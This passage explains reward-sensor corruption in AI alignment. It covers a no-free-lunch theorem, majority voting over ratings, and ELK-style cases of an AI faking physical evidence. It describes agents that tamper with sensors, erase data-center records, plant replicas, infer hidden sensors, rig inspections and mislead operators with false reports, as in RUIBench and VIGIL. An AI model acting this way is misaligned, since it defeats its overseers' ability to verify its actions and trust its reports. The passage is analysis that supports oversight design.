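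This leads to what Everitt and colleagues call a no-free-lunch theorem. A strategy's *regret* is how much less true reward it earns than the best strategy for someone who knows the world. If all reward functions and sensor errors are possible, the robot can't tell whether its sensor is wrong about the shower or about baking cakes, so every strategy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst strategy.

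The robot can avoid this problem if it can also learn a state's reward from elsewhere. Suppose it does useful work in the kitchen, where the true reward is 1, but not in the hall or the shower, where it is 0. If it observes only the reward of the room it is in, it sees 1, 0 and 1. Even if it knows that its sensor fails in at most one room, four sets of true rewards are possible: (1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 1), (1, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 1), the last of which gives a reward only in the shower.

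Now suppose the robot can learn about every room no matter which room it is in, for example from a person's ratings. Sensor errors depend on where the robot is when it receives a rating, not on which room the rating describes.

| Where the robot is | Rating of the kitchen | Rating of the hall | Rating of the shower |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hall | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shower (faulty sensor) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
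| Majority | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The majority is right about every room. In general, if the sensor fails in at most *q* states, more than 2*q* observations from different states guarantee a correct majority, because the correct observations outnumber the wrong ones. One observation from a state known to be safe is also enough. But if the sensor failed in the hall too, the second row would also read 1, 1, 1, and the majority would wrongly rate every room as 1. A majority vote needs at least five observation points to tolerate two failures.

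The same reasoning applies to a grader with several sensors, but the theorem holds only if *q* is limited. Rain damages sensors indiscriminately, whereas an agent that gains from a false reading may keep going until it controls a majority. Learning the true reward also helps only if the agent pursues it, since a robot that maximizes the observed reward would still go to the shower.

### When physical traces are independent

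Tampering with the physical world may leave too many traces to be practical. The Alignment Research Center takes this argument seriously, noting how hard it is to imagine a human rebellion today succeeding without leaving a trace. AI systems could help design sensors and look for their weaknesses. The owner can also reject a plan without proof of tampering, because an unexplained reading can be enough.

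The need to forge many traces makes ordinary physical tasks hard to fake. To fake a meal delivery thoroughly, a driver might have to forge the photo, the phone's location history and the restaurant's pickup record, alter a neighbor's doorbell video, and satisfy a customer who never got the food. That is far more work than one delivery fee would justify. This protection is weaker when a lot is at stake or when one change can affect many traces at once.

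The most obvious weakness is shared storage. If all seven vault cameras send their video to one recorder, and altering it takes 20 units of effort, tampering takes 20 units instead of 105. The same post describes a more extreme case, in which a "sensor reading" is whatever ends up in a data center, so an AI that controls the data center can erase the evidence from every sensor.

Sensors can also all be wrong at once even when the equipment works. A convincing replica of the diamond looks real on every camera because cameras only measure appearance. A scale might detect the replica, unless the two weigh the same. Adding a different kind of sensor is therefore more useful than adding another of the same kind.

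Hidden sensors help only while the agent doesn't know about them. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* points out that an AI might notice them or infer their positions from the owner's past behavior. The owner could also build an X-ray machine to check afterward whether the vault is empty, but the agent may be able to alter the image before the owner sees it. If the agent suggested the inspection, it could have chosen one that the fake would pass.

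These are worst cases, and the post presents them as possible rather than likely. In RUIBench and VIGIL, a false report was enough to mislead the operator, and no robot needed a replica diamond. An unannounced visit by someone with their own camera would be a good check on such robots. The check would be much less reliable if the agent scheduled the visit, opened the door and stored the photos.
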